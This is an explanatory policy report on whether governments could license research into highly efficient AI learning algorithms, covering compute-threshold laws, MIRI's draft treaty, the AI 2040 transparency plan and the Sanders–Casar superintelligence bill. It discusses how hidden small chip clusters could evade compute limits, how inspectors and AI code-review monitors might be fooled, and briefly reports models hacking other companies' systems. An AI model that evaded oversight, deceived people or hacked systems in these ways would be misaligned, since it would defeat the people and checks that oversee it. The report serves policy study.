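# Licensing research into highly efficient general learning algorithms

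## Why some want to license AI research instead of training runs

Under proposals to license AI research, researchers would need a government's permission before doing certain work on the design of AI systems. The AI laws that the European Union and several American states have passed instead place duties on the developers of very large AI models, which they identify mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. Supporters of controls on research think this measure will fail if somebody discovers a much more efficient way for machines to learn, because a dangerous system could then be built with a small amount of ordinary hardware.

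### Learning algorithms and compute

A learning algorithm is the procedure an AI system uses to improve from data or experience. In large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the algorithm repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, so that the model predicts text better. A training run is one round of this process.

"Compute" is the usual word for the amount of arithmetic all this adjusting takes. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, separates two meanings of the word. One is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The other is the capacity of the hardware, in operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations a second, and an "H100-equivalent" is that much capacity. A law can limit either the operations in a training run or the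 number of chips that someone may own without inspection.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute an algorithm needs to reach a given level of ability. If an old algorithm needs C operations to reach some score and a new one needs only C/g, the efficiency gain is g. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* multiplies this gain by the compute used to get "effective compute", so a laboratory that has a gain of 10 and uses 10^23 FLOP can do what would once have taken 10^24. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) writes the gain as a function of C, since a method may help a great deal in a large run and hardly at all in a small one. For example, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes how multi-query attention, a way of saving memory, brought little benefit to the small models on which researchers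 tested it in 2019 but became important as models grew.

### How rules based on compute work

A compute threshold is simple to apply. The developer estimates the total operations used to train a model and, if the total exceeds the number in the law, takes on the law's duties. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed it by the end of 2028. California's SB 53 combines a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a revenue threshold of $500 million. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

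The duties are mostly to plan and report. According to *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, the EU, California and New York all require developers to follow their own safety framework and to report on their models and on serious incidents. Maximum penalties range from $1 million in California to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover in the EU. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic asked Congress to go further by requiring independent testing of models above 10^25 FLOP and giving the government power to block their deployment (Quartz, 2026).

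These laws use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do, which is the justification given in the Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. A developer can calculate compute before a run begins, whereas nobody can reliably predict what an untrained model will be able to do. Large amounts of compute also require expensive chips in large buildings, which are hard to hide. But both advantages depend on dangerous abilities continuing to need a lot of compute. A fixed threshold covers more models as budgets grow, but it also misses models as capable as those it used to cover when better algorithms let developers train them with less compute. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* mentions a more familiar worry, that firms will stop just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would help with both problems only until it was low enough to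 cover home computers.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also notes that the California and New York laws impose obligations only on developers of models. A graduate student who invents a better learning algorithm, tests it on a few chips and publishes it has not trained a covered model, so the student has no duties under a compute threshold. This is true even if the algorithm cuts the compute everyone else needs by a factor of 100.

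### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks general AI will arrive in something like this way. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the cortex is more or less a single learning algorithm, and that the design of the whole brain is simple enough to fit in the genome. Yet with that same design, humans invented farming, science and computers, none of which evolution had prepared them for. He concludes that the brain uses a far more general learning algorithm than those in LLMs, one that neuroscientists do not yet understand.

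Byrnes expects an algorithm of this kind, rather than LLMs, to lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people across most tasks. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. He also estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute used for LLMs in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4, from that period, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so Byrnes's figure is roughly 2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is 1/500 of the European threshold and 1/5,000 of the Californian one.

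Byrnes thinks the research that leads to ASI is done by people who play with toy models (small demonstration systems) and post their papers and code online. He expects their results to look unimpressive for a long time. Once the approach does anything that resembles general intelligence, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research, and at most about two calendar years, would separate it from ASI. After that, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train ASI. Byrnes thinks that even if governments knew the location of every giant data centre and the code running in it, the knowledge would be only marginally helpful.

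The brain is good evidence that efficient general learning is possible, but much weaker evidence that a small group will find the algorithm soon or that the first working version will need little compute. Byrnes does not defend the compute estimate in the essay, and he estimates that the algorithm will arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he insists that nobody knows. In a long reply beneath the essay, a commenter disputes the sequence of events, arguing that a weaker, less efficient version would come first and that somebody would run it on a very large cluster. On this view, a system able to automate much of AI research would exist more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. If this is right, compute rules would apply to the first dangerous system but would still miss later versions that need little compute.

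According to another comment in the same discussion, a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, perhaps roughly the computation in a human lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. That amount of computation is fifteen times Byrnes's figure but still well below the legal thresholds. The regulatory problem also doesn't depend on Byrnes's low expectations of LLMs, because the algorithm would need just as little hardware if AI research agents built on LLMs found it first.

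Gundlach and colleagues provide the main evidence for the opposing view, that most algorithmic progress depends on large compute. They trace 88 per cent of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more in larger runs: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's LLMs) and a better balance between model size and data. For small runs, they find a total gain of less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field. This implies that people with few chips have benefited far less from new algorithms than large companies have.

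In July 2026 Byrnes added a note to the essay responding to this argument. He argues that the long series of improvements to LLMs comes from their particular reliance on data and compute, which a brain-like algorithm would not share. The history of LLMs cannot settle whether he is right, because it contains no example of the algorithm he has in mind. Even for LLMs, the evidence on how much progress depends on compute is mixed, because Barnett estimates that eight H100s would have been enough to develop about half of 36 innovations in leading open models.

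### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows what a more efficient algorithm would do to a compute limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP while leaving clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips never reach their full rated speed in training, so assume 40 per cent utilisation:

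16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second

10^24 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

Somebody who wanted to break the limit in secret would have to keep the cluster running, and undiscovered, for five years. If a new algorithm were 100 times as efficient, reaching the same ability would take 10^22 FLOP, far below the prohibited 10^24, and the same 16 chips would finish in about 18 days. Scher and colleagues make assumptions more favourable to the offender, with a faster number format and 50 per cent utilisation, under which 10^24 FLOP takes two years and 10^22 takes about a week.

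A hundredfold gain is plausible. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, rely on an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a hundredfold reduction takes a little over four years. A regulator could shrink the largest permitted cluster to match, but a 16-chip limit would then fall to about a sixth of one chip, and inspectors would have to check consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is feasible and consider it morally undesirable.

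They have two further reasons for wanting to restrict research as well as compute. First, progress sometimes jumps with little warning. By one estimate, the transformer alone brought a 7.2-fold gain, or about two years of ordinary progress. Second, as in Byrnes's scenario, an approach other than deep learning (training large neural networks, the method behind LLMs) might need so little compute that their agreement would fail if the approach succeeded.

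*Why a research ban?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for outlawing both the research and its publication. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking about efficient algorithms in private. They expect a ban on publishing to deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people and nearly all corporations, and would leave the rest to police and intelligence agencies. They offer no evidence for the figure, and the remaining 0.1 per cent matter a great deal if a single paper is enough to defeat the ban.

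Byrnes himself does not call for licensing. He thinks regulation of toy-model research is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time, and he points to an earlier American attempt to restrict exports of an algorithm, which did not stop the algorithm from spreading.

### Bans, licences and other controls

A call to restrict AI research could mean any of several laws. Suppose a researcher wants to test a new learning algorithm on eight chips in a university office. Under a ban, she may not run the experiment. Under a research licence, she may run it once an authority has approved the work. Registration is less strict, requiring her to declare the experiment, the chips or the laboratory to the state and usually to accept some conditions, such as inspection. Under a facility permit, anyone authorised to work in an approved laboratory may run the experiment there, but nobody may run it at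 home. With a professional licence, she qualifies once and then works largely on her own judgement, at the risk of losing the right to practise. Under a secrecy rule, she may run the experiment but may not tell others what she found.

Some of these instruments suit efficient algorithms better than others. Facility permits work best when the dangerous activity needs a special building, and running eight chips does not require one. A secrecy rule would directly target the step Byrnes worries about, from one capable group to tens of thousands, but the discoverer would still have the algorithm. A ban would apply to the discoverer too, but it would also stop a good deal of harmless engineering, because computer scientists routinely try to make software do the same job with less computation.

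Any licence needs a trigger that brings the duty into force, a licence holder, conditions, a means of detection and a penalty. The compute laws have counterparts to all five, although they do not require a licence to train a model.

| Part | Law based on compute | Possible licence for algorithm research |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A number, such as 10^26 FLOP | A description of the work, such as experiments meant to reduce the compute that general AI needs |
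| Licence holder | The developer of the model | The researcher, the employer or the laboratory |
| Conditions | A safety framework and incident reports | Approved methods, security measures, review before publication |
| Means of detection | Company reports, chip sales, power use | Inspections, interviews, whistleblowers, monitoring of publications |
| Penalty | Fines, in the EU up to a share of turnover | Loss of the licence or of funding, fines, prosecution |

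The hardest part to write is probably the rule for when a license is required. A developer can check before starting whether a training run will exceed a compute threshold, but even the person doing an experiment may not know whether it "advances general AI", because the same mathematics may speed up both a medical image classifier and a chatbot. Penalties also need rethinking, since a fine based on turnover would do little to deter someone with no turnover.

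Governments have faced versions of these difficulties before, in controlling research on dangerous pathogens, nuclear technology, cryptography and human embryos. Four questions help in judging how far each precedent carries over to AI:

- Definition: what exactly did the rule cover, and could researchers tell beforehand whether they needed permission?
- Enforcement: how did the authorities find out about breaches, and what happened to the people responsible?
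- Relocation: did the work move to places with looser rules, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage?
- Rediscovery: did other people find the same thing independently, so that the control brought a delay at most?

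## The draft US–China agreement to restrict algorithm research

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 would limit research as well as compute. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, stop the restricted work within their own borders and pressure countries that did not join. The drafters accept that the political will for this does not yet exist, and offer the agreement as an end goal with a staged plan for reaching it.

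### What the draft would restrict

The research rules are in Article VIII. They apply only to work that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the agreement harder to verify, and they name four kinds:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute it needs
- ways of spreading training over many sites that would allow ASI development outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to get round the compute limits
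- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Learning algorithms come under the first item. The chip items protect the limits on compute, because a data centre with more efficient chips draws less power and is easier to hide. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal if it does not advance general cognitive abilities.

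The draft defines ASI as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody can measure an experiment against that definition. A researcher who has cut training compute by 30 per cent must guess whether the saving is "dramatic" and whether it brings such a system any closer. In their commentary on the article, Scher and colleagues write that the prohibition would need to cover all research that might make AIs more capable or more efficient to train, without specifying a minimum gain. Under the treaty's wording, however, each of thirteen successive 30 per cent savings might be legal, although together they would reduce the compute a hundredfold.

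The draft divides restricted research into prohibited research and controlled research, which could continue. Governments would have to monitor controlled projects and open them to review by an international office. This is closer to registration than to a research licence, because nothing in Article VIII requires scientists to get permission before starting. The article also leaves the decision about what belongs in each category for later, so a reader cannot tell from the text which kinds of algorithm research would remain legal.

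The draft bans governments from assisting, encouraging or sharing prohibited research, as well as conducting it. Its examples include funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing. Scher and colleagues explain this breadth with the case of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second, who operates chips in a third. They want all three states to be responsible. They also suggest that governments start by restricting funding and publication because, they argue, most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. The ban on teaching might be harder for university lecturers to follow, since the article has no exception for methods already in textbooks.

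### Who would redraw the boundary

The draft would create an international agency, the Coalition Technical Body. Every member state would send a representative to the agency's Research Controls division, which would decide which research is controlled and which is prohibited, answer questions from scientists, and change the categories as the field developed. An Executive Council would sit above the agency. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and either could veto a change.

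If waiting for the usual process would create a security risk, the agency's Director-General can move the boundary of restricted research immediately. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it by consensus. For example, if a university group posted an algorithm that trains a good language model on a single graphics card, the Director-General could prohibit further work that same day. If either government then withheld approval because it thought the algorithm harmless or useful, the prohibition would end after thirty days.

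An algorithm can spread in an afternoon, so some procedure of this kind seems unavoidable. But a student could begin an experiment legally and be breaking the law before she finished it. Anyone who read a public order against a specific technique would also learn that experts expect the technique to work. Article IX requires each country to set up a secure channel for reporting and containing accidental discoveries, so the student could report her result there, but it doesn't guarantee her immunity for doing so.

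### The list of approved techniques

Another part of the draft applies without anyone having to decide what counts as progress toward ASI. Anyone planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP must first report it, hand over the code and give the agency supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve the run in writing. They also check that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the agency maintains. The draft defines methods broadly, including model architectures, training algorithms and ways of preparing data, but it excludes prompting, which does not change a model's parameters.

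This part of the agreement is a licence in the full sense because it requires permission before the work begins. Inspectors' work is also manageable, since comparing code with a list is much easier than predicting where an idea will lead. The agency could make exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars, in some cases even above the general prohibition threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

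Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no approval and may use any method that Article VIII allows. Steven Byrnes guessed that training a human-level system would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, so such a run would legally need approval. But the draft lets people keep 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and at 40 per cent utilisation those chips would finish the run in about five weeks with no inspector present. The smaller experiments leading up to it would fall below the threshold, so only the vaguer rules of Article VIII would apply to them.

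### The broader treaty in the book's supplement

The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book contains a second version of the treaty. Its *Article VIII* has the same division between controlled and banned research and the same prohibition on funding, teaching and publishing banned work, but its categories are wider. They cover any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that makes AI more capable, or more efficient to develop, deploy or use, however small the gain. The article has no exemption for medical or other applications, and it adds a fifth category, research into AI "paradigms beyond machine learning".

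The MIRI draft also covers AI paradigms other than machine learning, but only when the research would materially advance progress toward ASI or undermine verification. Scher and colleagues say governments might later need to restrict brain-inspired AI, connectomics (the mapping of connections between neurons) and rule-based AI. They worry that a treaty limited to machine learning would encourage researchers to develop AI that technically falls outside it.

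The table below applies both texts to some invented projects.

| Project | MIRI draft | Treaty in the book's supplement |
|---|---|---|
| A training method that saves 5 per cent of a chatbot's compute | Probably unrestricted, because the saving is small | Restricted |
| A training method that saves 99 per cent | Restricted | Restricted |
| A brain-like learner that solves toy puzzles on a gaming card | Unrestricted unless officials conclude that it would materially advance toward ASI | Restricted if it counts as a paradigm beyond machine learning |
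| New research on rule-based software for checking tax returns | Unrestricted | Restricted, on a literal reading |
| A better tumour detector | Unrestricted | Unrestricted unless its method would also improve frontier models |
| Software for training models across thousands of home computers | Restricted if it would enable ASI outside monitored facilities | Restricted |
| A way to get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer | Unclear: the article covers training methods, while the commentary also mentions the running of models | Unclear: the article covers efficiency in use, but only through methods used to create frontier models |

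If Byrnes is right, the brain-like learner is the most important project to restrict, and neither text deals with it well. Under the MIRI draft, officials would have to recognise the importance of a program that he expects to look unimpressive until about two years before ASI. The supplement's fifth category doesn't require that foresight. However, a brain-like algorithm learns from experience, which computer scientists ordinarily call machine learning, so a defence lawyer could argue that the category doesn't apply. The category more clearly covers the tax software, though it threatens nobody. Officials could class such work as controlled instead of banned, which would subject its developers to monitoring. A rule against research on any general learning algorithm would cover the brain-like learner, but it would also restrict work in statistics, robotics and neuroscience.

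### How inspectors would look for forbidden research

Both treaties leave penalties to national law. Scher and colleagues think the penalties may need to be severe and suggest that governments consider treating the deliberate pursuit of ASI as a crime against humanity.

To find violations, the MIRI draft relies on interviews with researchers, auditors inside risky organisations, whistleblower protections and checks on where people who used to do restricted research now work. *Article IX* in the book's supplement would also have officials monitor these people's whereabouts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and some 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Keeping track of a large share of the company staff is at least conceivable, but the drafters concede that work on an alternative paradigm might involve only a few people with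 ordinary hardware.

A government that suspected another of a violation could request a short-notice inspection. But the Executive Council would have to agree by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines detection at greater length but leaves open exactly what research a treaty should prohibit. The paper considers three kinds of violator: a government running a secret project, perhaps with hidden data centres; an established and generally law-abiding organisation, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek; and a rogue academic or other researcher with few resources, who would make progress slowly or through a new paradigm, if at all. It then lists 28 mechanisms in four groups.

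| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, monitoring what AI models are doing |
| Spread of models and knowledge | 3 | Keeping algorithms secret, preventing the development of AI that can do AI research |

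Scher ranks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies highest for detecting secret projects. Rewards for whistleblowers could be modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected from offenders and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For declared organisations, Scher favours automated methods, above all an AI system that reads their code and flags possible violations without showing trade secrets to human inspectors. Someone would still have to confirm that the system had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

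Advance registration is the mechanism most like a research licence. High-risk organisations would submit their plans, and officials would screen them before work began. Scher expects this mainly to prevent accidental violations. It would also make it harder for deliberate violators to claim they had misunderstood the rules. But officials would have to predict the effects of research before it was done.

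The law would discourage many people regardless of how much illegal research inspectors found. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If the gradual improvement of LLMs slowed in proportion to effort, then even at 10 per cent, a hundredfold gain in efficiency that now takes about four years would take about forty.

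The guess is less reassuring about a single breakthrough. Suppose 10,000 people now do relevant research, which is within Scher's range, and effort falls to 1 per cent, the equivalent of 100 full-time researchers. Byrnes thinks that 30 person-years or less will separate the first signs of general intelligence from ASI, and 100 people could supply that in under four months. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that all of them choose the right approach and that secrecy does not slow them down. But the people who carried on after a ban would not be a random sample, since some would be the ones most convinced that they were close.

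Scher's favoured mechanisms are also weakest against a researcher working alone, who has no colleagues to inform on them and does not belong to an organisation where inspectors review the code. Scher judges a cluster of about eight H100s to be effectively undetectable. Inspectors might still catch a researcher who published their results out of conviction, but other people could have copied the results by then.

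Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem, especially once AI systems can do the research themselves. A secret project would then need chips but no human experts, so there would be fewer people who might reveal it. But intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than intensive monitoring of scientists. Scher concludes that it remains uncertain how easily countries could verify research restrictions, and warns that governments could misuse the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

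### Publishing the research instead

The AI Futures Project, a US non-profit, would do nearly the opposite with research results. In July 2026 it released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to slow research, force AI companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries. The announcement, *AI 2040 Plan A*, presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast.

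A supplement, *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, describes the openness in detail. Companies would do frontier research in special data centres under American and Chinese monitoring. Code, experiments and the reasoning of AI systems would go into a database that anyone could request information from. Model weights (the parameters of a finished model) would go into a separate database that no human could view directly. To stop the weights from leaking, the centres would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and publish a copy of everything that left. At that speed, a research paper and its code would take seconds to send, and a one-terabyte model would take about 12 days.

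The supplement compares this with stricter arrangements and gives rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak:

- Total research transparency: about 67 per cent.
- Filtered transparency, in which researchers work inside a security boundary but go home, and auditors release edited reports: about 47 per cent.
- Algorithmic security, in which researchers and auditors stay on site and cannot communicate with the outside: about 14 per cent.

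Even under full transparency, some progress would not leak, because it consists of large datasets that would remain secret. The supplement treats people as the main route by which algorithms would leak, since a researcher can often memorise an algorithm. The averages therefore probably understate the risk of a leak for the kind of compact, very efficient learning algorithm that Byrnes expects.

The supplement also considers a ban on compute-intensive AI research, which it likens to MIRI's proposal, and assumes that nobody would discover new algorithms under it. That assumption is too optimistic, because research could continue on small machines, which the ban would not cover.

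The AI Futures Project accepts the leaks because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. If only companies and a few officials can see the research, the officials depend on advice from employees of the companies they are supposed to regulate. If everything were public, rival companies, academics and courts could check safety arguments. Publication would also weaken the incentive to race, because companies would have less reason to fund the search for better algorithms if they had to share them at once.

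Under Plan A, governments would see all the research, agree to ban the kinds they considered dangerous, and steer companies toward making progress through larger training runs. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a sympathetic commentary from Planned Obsolescence, sums up the idea as "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that".

The US and China could find it hard to agree on which research is dangerous. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results on continual learning in 2031 and thinks further investment might produce a system that learns on the job from relatively little data. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes this example and objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes short of each side destroying the other's computing capacity. A member of the Plan A team replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose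 and had chosen to let countries handle disagreements case by case. MIRI's draft has a procedure, but it includes two vetoes, so a serious dispute might end in similar bargaining.

Small improvements would also cause problems. One commenter on the scenario imagined an Indian company that publishes a paper about a training dataset. Academics feel that the company's model has become cleverer, although standard benchmarks do not directly show it, and they complain that the paper is too vague to reconstruct the work fully. Foreign regulators would then have to decide whether to object based on emails describing people's impressions of the model.

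Publication is also irreversible. Commenters on the *AI 2040 Plan A* announcement pointed out that a government could abandon secrecy later but could never take back a published algorithm, and that new techniques might make existing open-weight models dangerous. (Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download.)

### The dispute over secrecy

In another discussion of the scenario, a critic argued that Plan A would do nothing to stop researchers from finding and publishing an algorithm that could run on modest hardware. The critic wanted to confine advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearances, with criminal penalties for spreading it. American and Chinese officials would work permanently in each other's laboratories. The critic considered slower research to be most of the benefit.

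A defender of the plan answered that it does try to slow algorithmic progress, partly by making it unprofitable to hoard discoveries. The critic replied that researchers had freely published most of the important advances in AI, including Google's transformer. This is a good objection, because compulsory publication may weaken a company's motive to fund algorithm research but does little to discourage academics who build toy models and would publish anyway. Another commenter argued that the whole danger was unlikely because about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale.

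One of the scenario's authors replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and the companies' safety arguments. He was still open to stricter rules if there were enough political support and a way to reduce the harm. The critic doubted that more information would help, because people who still dismissed the danger had already ignored plenty of evidence.

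A commenter asked the critic what would happen once somebody found the algorithm. With officials in each other's laboratories, the American and Chinese governments would both have it. Each could then run it in secret on a few machines, and neither could be sure that the other was holding back. The agreement would survive only if both governments feared ASI enough to refuse to build it even when they suspected a rival of doing so. The critic agreed that the situation would be very bad, and put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95 per cent, but still thought secrecy was worth having for any delay it brought before that point.

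## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and other licensing bills

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House). The bill would ban superintelligence in the United States. It would also require the government to pursue international agreements, but the American rules would not depend on them. Some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause unless other countries agree to one too, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

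Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder AI laws.

### What the bill would ban

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) explains that the bill defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers AI systems that outperform people at most kinds of mental work. The second resembles the definition in MIRI's draft treaty, but it covers systems that could disempower humanity as well as those that could destroy it.

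An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a wider definition. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. An AI that was only as good as a competent person at most office work would have met that definition but not the later one.

Developers could break the law long before they built a superintelligence. The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which Reason, a libertarian magazine, reports that it defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. They include the capacity to:

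- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get round restrictions in order to hack into computers
- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

A system that meets any one of these criteria is covered. The ban would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, and deployment includes use inside the company that made it. It would therefore apply to many more people than the compute laws, which place duties only on developers. An investor or a charity could commit an offence by paying for the work.

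Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their summary also includes a "corporate death penalty", under which the government would dissolve the company. The criminal penalties apply to both reckless and intentional violations.

### The pause and the permits

The bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI, which its official summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, the same threshold as in the EU's AI Act. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Because the bill sets no end date, a president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

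After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. This is a full licensing regime. Officials could learn about a new learning algorithm from the plans before a large company used it. They would also monitor systems throughout their life cycles, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

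### Whether it reaches research on an algorithm

A student who works out on paper a learning algorithm that needs a thousandth of the usual compute could probably publish it without permission, because the bill's prohibitions apply to systems and she has not built one. A law that stopped her would also have to comply with the constitutional protection of speech.

Next she writes the program and trains a toy model on a gaming card. The pause would not apply to her, because even the human-level training run that Steven Byrnes imagines would use about 1/500 of the 10^25 threshold. The ban on precursor characteristics might apply to her. If the six characteristics are only examples, a prosecutor could argue that the ability to learn almost any task from little data "could lead to" superintelligence. If the list is complete, the prosecutor would have to show that her model had one of the six.

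The most promising candidate would be the capacity to modify its own functions. But every learning algorithm changes its own parameters, so if a court counted that as self-modification, spam filters would be illegal. Judges would probably read the phrase more narrowly, for example as software that rewrites its own code, and the student's toy model might not do that.

The prosecutor could also have cited the earlier summary's phrase about systems that can "easily be modified," arguing that training the same program for longer might make it far more capable. But nobody could prove this about a particular toy model without training it for longer.

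According to the sponsors' summary, the bill would also penalize attempts. In criminal law an attempt normally requires intent, so someone who openly set out to build a superintelligence could be guilty before succeeding, while a student who was curious about learning algorithms would not be. The bill thus comes closest to controlling algorithm research when the researcher announces a forbidden goal. It would do little about what Byrnes fears most, which is that a curious person posts the code and thousands of others can use it.

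### The objection that existing models would be illegal

In November 2026 Reason argued that the bill would outlaw AI systems already in use. Its main evidence was the sponsors' announcement, when they introduced the bill, that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursor characteristics.

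The second is somewhat open to argument. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that month that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Lawyers could dispute whether a doubling means that AI has "greatly" accelerated research. But the bill also applies to systems that automate research, and Reason points out that "automate" has no such qualifier. Read literally, the bill might even cover an ordinary program that tries different settings for a training run and keeps the best.

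Casar told reporters at the launch that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. His statement responds to a complaint about the pause, which has a compute threshold, but not to a complaint about the precursor ban.

The sponsors' other statements suggest they would accept much of this consequence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, justifies the bill with recent incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked into other companies' systems. In the same announcement, Casar calls for an immediate ban on AI that is "too powerful to control". The department's power to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities implies that companies could keep some models after altering them. Removal might work for knowledge of how to make a virus, but it would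 be much harder for AI research, because a model that is good at programming and mathematics is likely to be useful for designing other models.

Other critics object to the aim. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would deprive Americans of medical progress and lower prices. The Alliance for Secure AI, which shares the sponsors' worries about superintelligence, praised them for taking it seriously but asked for a more measured approach.

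Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thinks it might win some Republican votes. The existing bill uses the term once without defining it, so the drafters would have to decide how much human involvement exempts a project from the ban. A narrow bill could stop a company from setting thousands of AI agents to search for a more efficient learning algorithm, but it wouldn't restrict the student with her gaming card.

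### Earlier and milder licensing proposals

Licensing AI models is an older idea in Washington. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that an agency should license AI efforts above a certain level of capability. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. The licence would have required companies to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents. Congress did not enact the framework.

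Hawley's 2025 bill was narrower. According to the text on congress.wiki, developers of advanced AI would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and could not deploy a system otherwise. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Officials could obtain details of a model's training and architecture, which might reveal an important new algorithm, but only after a developer had used the algorithm in an advanced system.

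Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed another version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier laboratories would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit resident evaluators, and the government could block dangerous training. Amodei opposes a general pause but would make laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This restriction on research addresses the same danger as the first precursor characteristic in the Sanders–Casar bill, which would forbid anyone to have such a model. Neither rule gives officials a way to find an independent researcher who has only eight chips.

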